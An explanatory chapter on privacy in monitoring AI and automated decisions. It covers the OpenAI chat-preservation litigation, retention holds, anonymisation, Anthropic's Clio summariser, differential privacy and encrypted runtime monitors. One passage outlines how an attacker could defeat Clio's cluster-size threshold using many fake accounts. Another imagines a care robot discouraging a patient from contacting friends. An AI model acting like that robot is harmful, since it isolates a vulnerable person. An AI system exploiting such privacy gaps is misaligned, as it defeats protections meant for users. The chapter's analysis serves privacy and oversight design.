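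OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving output from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had listed.

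By then the two sides were also fighting over who could read stored chats. OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, with identifying details removed. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the material's relevance. OpenAI complied, under controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

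PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 outputs in this sample that repeated text word for word, or about one in 830,000 conversations. OpenAI cites the figure in its defence. The news organisations have asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. On 2 November 2026, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question.

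ChatGPT users who had asked about a divorce or an illness had no part in this dispute, but their conversations became possible evidence in it. The same could happen to the records of an ethical monitor. A family might accept a recorder in a care robot so that somebody can investigate a fall, and an insurer or a divorce lawyer might later ask for the log. A court can override an operator's retention policy, but it cannot obtain data that the operator never collected or had already destroyed.

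### Keeping less data, or keeping it elsewhere

Deleting records quickly gives the strongest protection, but it destroys evidence. An operator can reduce this loss by deleting routine records after, say, 30 days and placing a *hold* on the relevant ones after an incident. A care robot could trigger the hold when it detects a fall, or the patient or a relative could do so by pressing a button. The hold should cover only the hours around the incident, unlike the order against OpenAI, which covered the chats of millions of unrelated people.

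A hold works only if somebody notices the problem before the records are deleted, and a daughter may take months to realise that the robot has been discouraging her mother from phoning friends. The operator could therefore delete images after a week but keep decision codes for a year, which might be enough to show the pattern.

Another remedy is to keep the log inside the robot, so that the manufacturer has no central collection for a thief or a court to target. An investigator would then visit the home and copy what they needed. But a fire could destroy the log, and the manufacturer could not compare logs from different robots to find a common fault. The robot's owner might also have a reason to tamper with the log, for example a care home that wants to conceal neglect. A hash of the log held by an outsider would at least expose any tampering.

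The operator can also store less detail. A robot could store only the words it recognised instead of a recording of the patient's voice. But if it recorded "up" when she said "stop", the investigator could not discover the mistake. One compromise is to keep the last minute of sound in temporary memory and save it only when something goes wrong.

People may still be identifiable after their names are removed from a log. Suppose a log contains each person's sex, date of birth and district, and a district has 10,000 residents. With two sexes and 80 years of birth dates, there are about 58,400 combinations. If residents are spread evenly among them, about 84 per cent are the only person in the district with their combination. Someone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could then find that neighbour's record. Conversations are even harder to anonymise, because people describe their jobs, families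 and illnesses in their own words.

Replacing each name with a code, or *pseudonym*, lets an investigator follow one person through a log without knowing who they are. An auditor can match two companies' records if both use the same codes, but so can anyone who steals both logs. If the codes differ, the auditor cannot tell that two records concern the same loan applicant, and would not have discovered the bank's missing incomes.

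The last of these remedies is to publish only totals. An operator can count approvals easily, but it needs another method to summarise conversations.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio, the tool behind the study of Claude's values, so that its staff could learn how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse at a named hospital in Trieste and that her manager has refused her maternity leave. Clio processes the conversation in these steps:

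1. Claude extracts the features that the analyst wants to study, such as the topic, and leaves out personal details. The result might be "the user wants help with a dispute over parental leave".
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the similar ones into clusters.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster, again without personal details. This one might be "advice on disputes over leave from work".
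4. Clio drops clusters that contain too few different users or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that might identify somebody.
6. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, which staff can browse.

In its 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic tested these protections by having Claude rate the text for privacy at successive stages, from one to five. Private details became rarer over these stages, and almost none reached the final descriptions. This is good evidence that the layers work on ordinary conversations. But if Claude does not detect that only one person in Trieste has a particular job, it may leave the job in a summary and also give that summary a good privacy rating.

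The tests also don't guarantee that the system can withstand a deliberate attack. An attacker who suspected that the nurse had written to Claude could open many accounts and write similar conversations, so that a cluster about her case reached the minimum size. The attacker would still need to see the results and get past Claude's final check.

Clio protects users' privacy from the people who read its results. Anthropic still holds the original conversations until it deletes them, so a court could demand them.

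### Adding noise to the counts

Even exact totals can give a person away. If a bank reports 40 approvals among 80 applicants on Monday and 41 among 81 on Tuesday, anyone who knows who applied on Tuesday knows that the bank approved that person. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to published figures. A method M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any set of possible results S and any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data,

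P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A small ε means the published figure would be almost equally likely whatever the bank had decided about that person, so it reveals very little about the decision.

The usual choice for counts is *Laplace noise*, which is centred on zero and has a scale b. One person's decision changes a count of approvals by at most 1, so ε = 1/b, and noise of scale 2 gives ε = 0.5. Any published result is then at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely under one decision as under the other.

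The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b, or about 2.8 approvals. In a group of 40 applicants, that is 0.07 of the acceptance rate. The noise in the two groups is independent, so the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of

2b / n = 4 / 40 = 0.1.

This is as large as the alarm threshold that Baumeister and colleagues used. Even if the employer had accepted equal numbers from both groups, the noise would push the gap past 0.1 about 27 per cent of the time.

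With more applicants, the problem disappears quickly. The last column of this table shows the ordinary effect of chance when everyone has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance:

| Applicants per group | Standard deviation from privacy noise | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 4,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

As the number of applicants grows, the error from privacy noise shrinks in proportion to that number, while the error from chance shrinks only with its square root. A large bank can therefore protect its applicants' privacy with almost no loss of accuracy. The noise is a bigger problem for small minorities. If a bank has only 40 applicants from an ethnic group, a noisy count is of little use, and that group may be the one that most needs monitoring.

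Repeated publication weakens the protection, because a reader can average the noise away. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. The bank has 2,000 applicants in each age group per quarter, and the schedules below all give each applicant a total ε of 0.5 over 90 days:

| What the bank publishes | Standard deviation of the noise in the quarter's gap |
|---|---|
| One total at the end of the quarter | 0.2 percentage points |
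| Each day's new approvals, which readers add up | 1.9 points |
| A running total every day | 18 points |

The running total does so badly because each applicant from the first day appears in all 90 figures. With a limit of five points, the bank could use the first schedule comfortably and the second with some caution, but the third would be useless. Baumeister and colleagues plan to build such privacy mechanisms into their monitoring tool, FairMon.

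In all of these schedules, the bank still holds the exact data. Applicants who don't trust the bank could add the noise themselves, by giving their true group with a probability of three in four and the other group otherwise. With two groups of equal size, the measured gap would be half the real one. An analyst could correct for this by doubling the measured gap, but that also doubles the statistical error, so the bank would need about four times as many applicants for the same precision.

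### Checking a rule without seeing the data

A regulator may want to check a bank every day without holding any of its customers' data. The bank could check itself and report the result, but then the regulator would have to trust the bank. Cryptography offers another option, in which the regulator learns only whether the bank has broken a rule.

*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) adapts a technique called *garbled circuits*. The protocol first turns the rule into a network of simple logical operations. The monitored system encrypts each operation and sends the encrypted network to the monitor, which can work through it but learns only whether the system broke the rule in that round. The monitor also carries forward whatever the rule has to remember, such as a running count, without being able to read it. A second version of the protocol keeps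 the rule secret from the monitored system.

Protecting privacy makes checks slower. On an ordinary personal computer, the version with a secret rule took 0.23 to 0.30 seconds per check for simple rules, but about 19 seconds for a rule about staff entering and leaving a building.

Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, made such checks much faster by dividing the monitor among three computers. The monitored system splits every number into three random-looking pieces that add up to the original, ignoring multiples of 256. Two approvals, each recorded as 1, might be split like this:

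| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum | Value after removing multiples of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 37 | 210 | 10 | 257 | 1 |
| Second approval | 90 | 5 | 162 | 257 | 1 |
| Total | 127 | 215 | 172 | 514 | 2 |

Each computer adds up its own column, which reveals nothing about either decision. Only the three totals together give the number of approvals. Multiplications and comparisons are harder and require the computers to exchange messages, but the principle is the same.

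| Rule | 2025 protocol | 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's blood sugar stays within limits | 0.23–0.24 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Staff of one type in a building never outnumber those of another | 19 seconds | 0.07 seconds for 10 doors, 0.18 for 1,000 |
| No program locks or unlocks the same lock twice in a row | 20 seconds | 0.16 seconds for 100 locks, 1.27 for 1,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the two papers used different settings and blood-sugar rules. Still, the newer system's times are short enough for many kinds of live monitoring. Even 20 seconds would be fast enough for a bank that reports once a day. Neither paper tested a fairness rule, but demographic parity needs only counts, multiplications and a comparison, all of which the newer system supports.

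The extra speed comes from assuming that the three computers are independent. In the tested set-up, any two could have reconstructed the data by pooling their pieces. Applicants would have some reason to trust the arrangement if a regulator, a consumer group and a university each ran one computer, but much less if one cloud company hosted all three.

Both protocols also assume that everyone follows the procedure, so neither stops a bank from feeding the monitor false decisions. An outsider could check for this by asking a sample of applicants what the bank had told them and comparing their answers with encrypted records the bank had committed to earlier, but some applicants would have to give up their privacy.

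If the monitor reports only that a breach occurred, the regulator doesn't know which group suffered or by how much, and has to ask for the records. Privacy then depends on how rarely the regulator has to ask. These methods are also far from practical for judging conversations. The 2025 protocol took about 19 seconds to check a rule with about 7,000 logical operations, while even a small language model needs billions of operations for each word.

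### Do people speak differently when somebody is watching?

Privacy protections reduce what outsiders learn, but people who don't know about them or don't trust them may still hold back. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied a related effect by tracking visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits dropped abruptly after the revelations. Reading about such subjects is legal, so the most likely explanation is that some people feared attracting attention, though changes in the news could also have affected interest.

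*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues, reports an experiment that more closely resembles chatbot use. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more openly. If people confide in a machine partly because they think no human is listening, they may confide less once they learn that a reviewer can read flagged conversations.

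Neither study measured how an ethical monitor affects users of a modern AI system, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It could be serious for people in a crisis, who may need help most and have the most to hide. The effect could also mislead the operator. In the study of users' autonomy, about one Claude conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. If three in ten of those users stopped mentioning their troubles after an announcement about monitoring, the observed rate would fall to about one in 430, and the operator might mistake this for an improvement.

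Secret monitoring would avoid that distortion, but it would deceive users, and data-protection law generally requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data. An operator can instead describe the monitoring specifically. "Software checks chats for signs of danger, and a trained reviewer may read the ones it flags" tells users more than "we may monitor your conversations" and is likely to worry them less.

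Organisations change their behaviour under monitoring too. Henzinger and colleagues cite the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal in England, in which a focus on financial targets led to the neglect of patients. They offer this as a reason to hide the rule from the monitored system, since a hospital can't aim at a target it doesn't know. But if an ethical requirement is secret, a bank can't correct its conduct to meet it, and applicants can't debate whether it is fair. The regulator could instead publish the requirement and keep secret only which branches or weeks it will examine closely.
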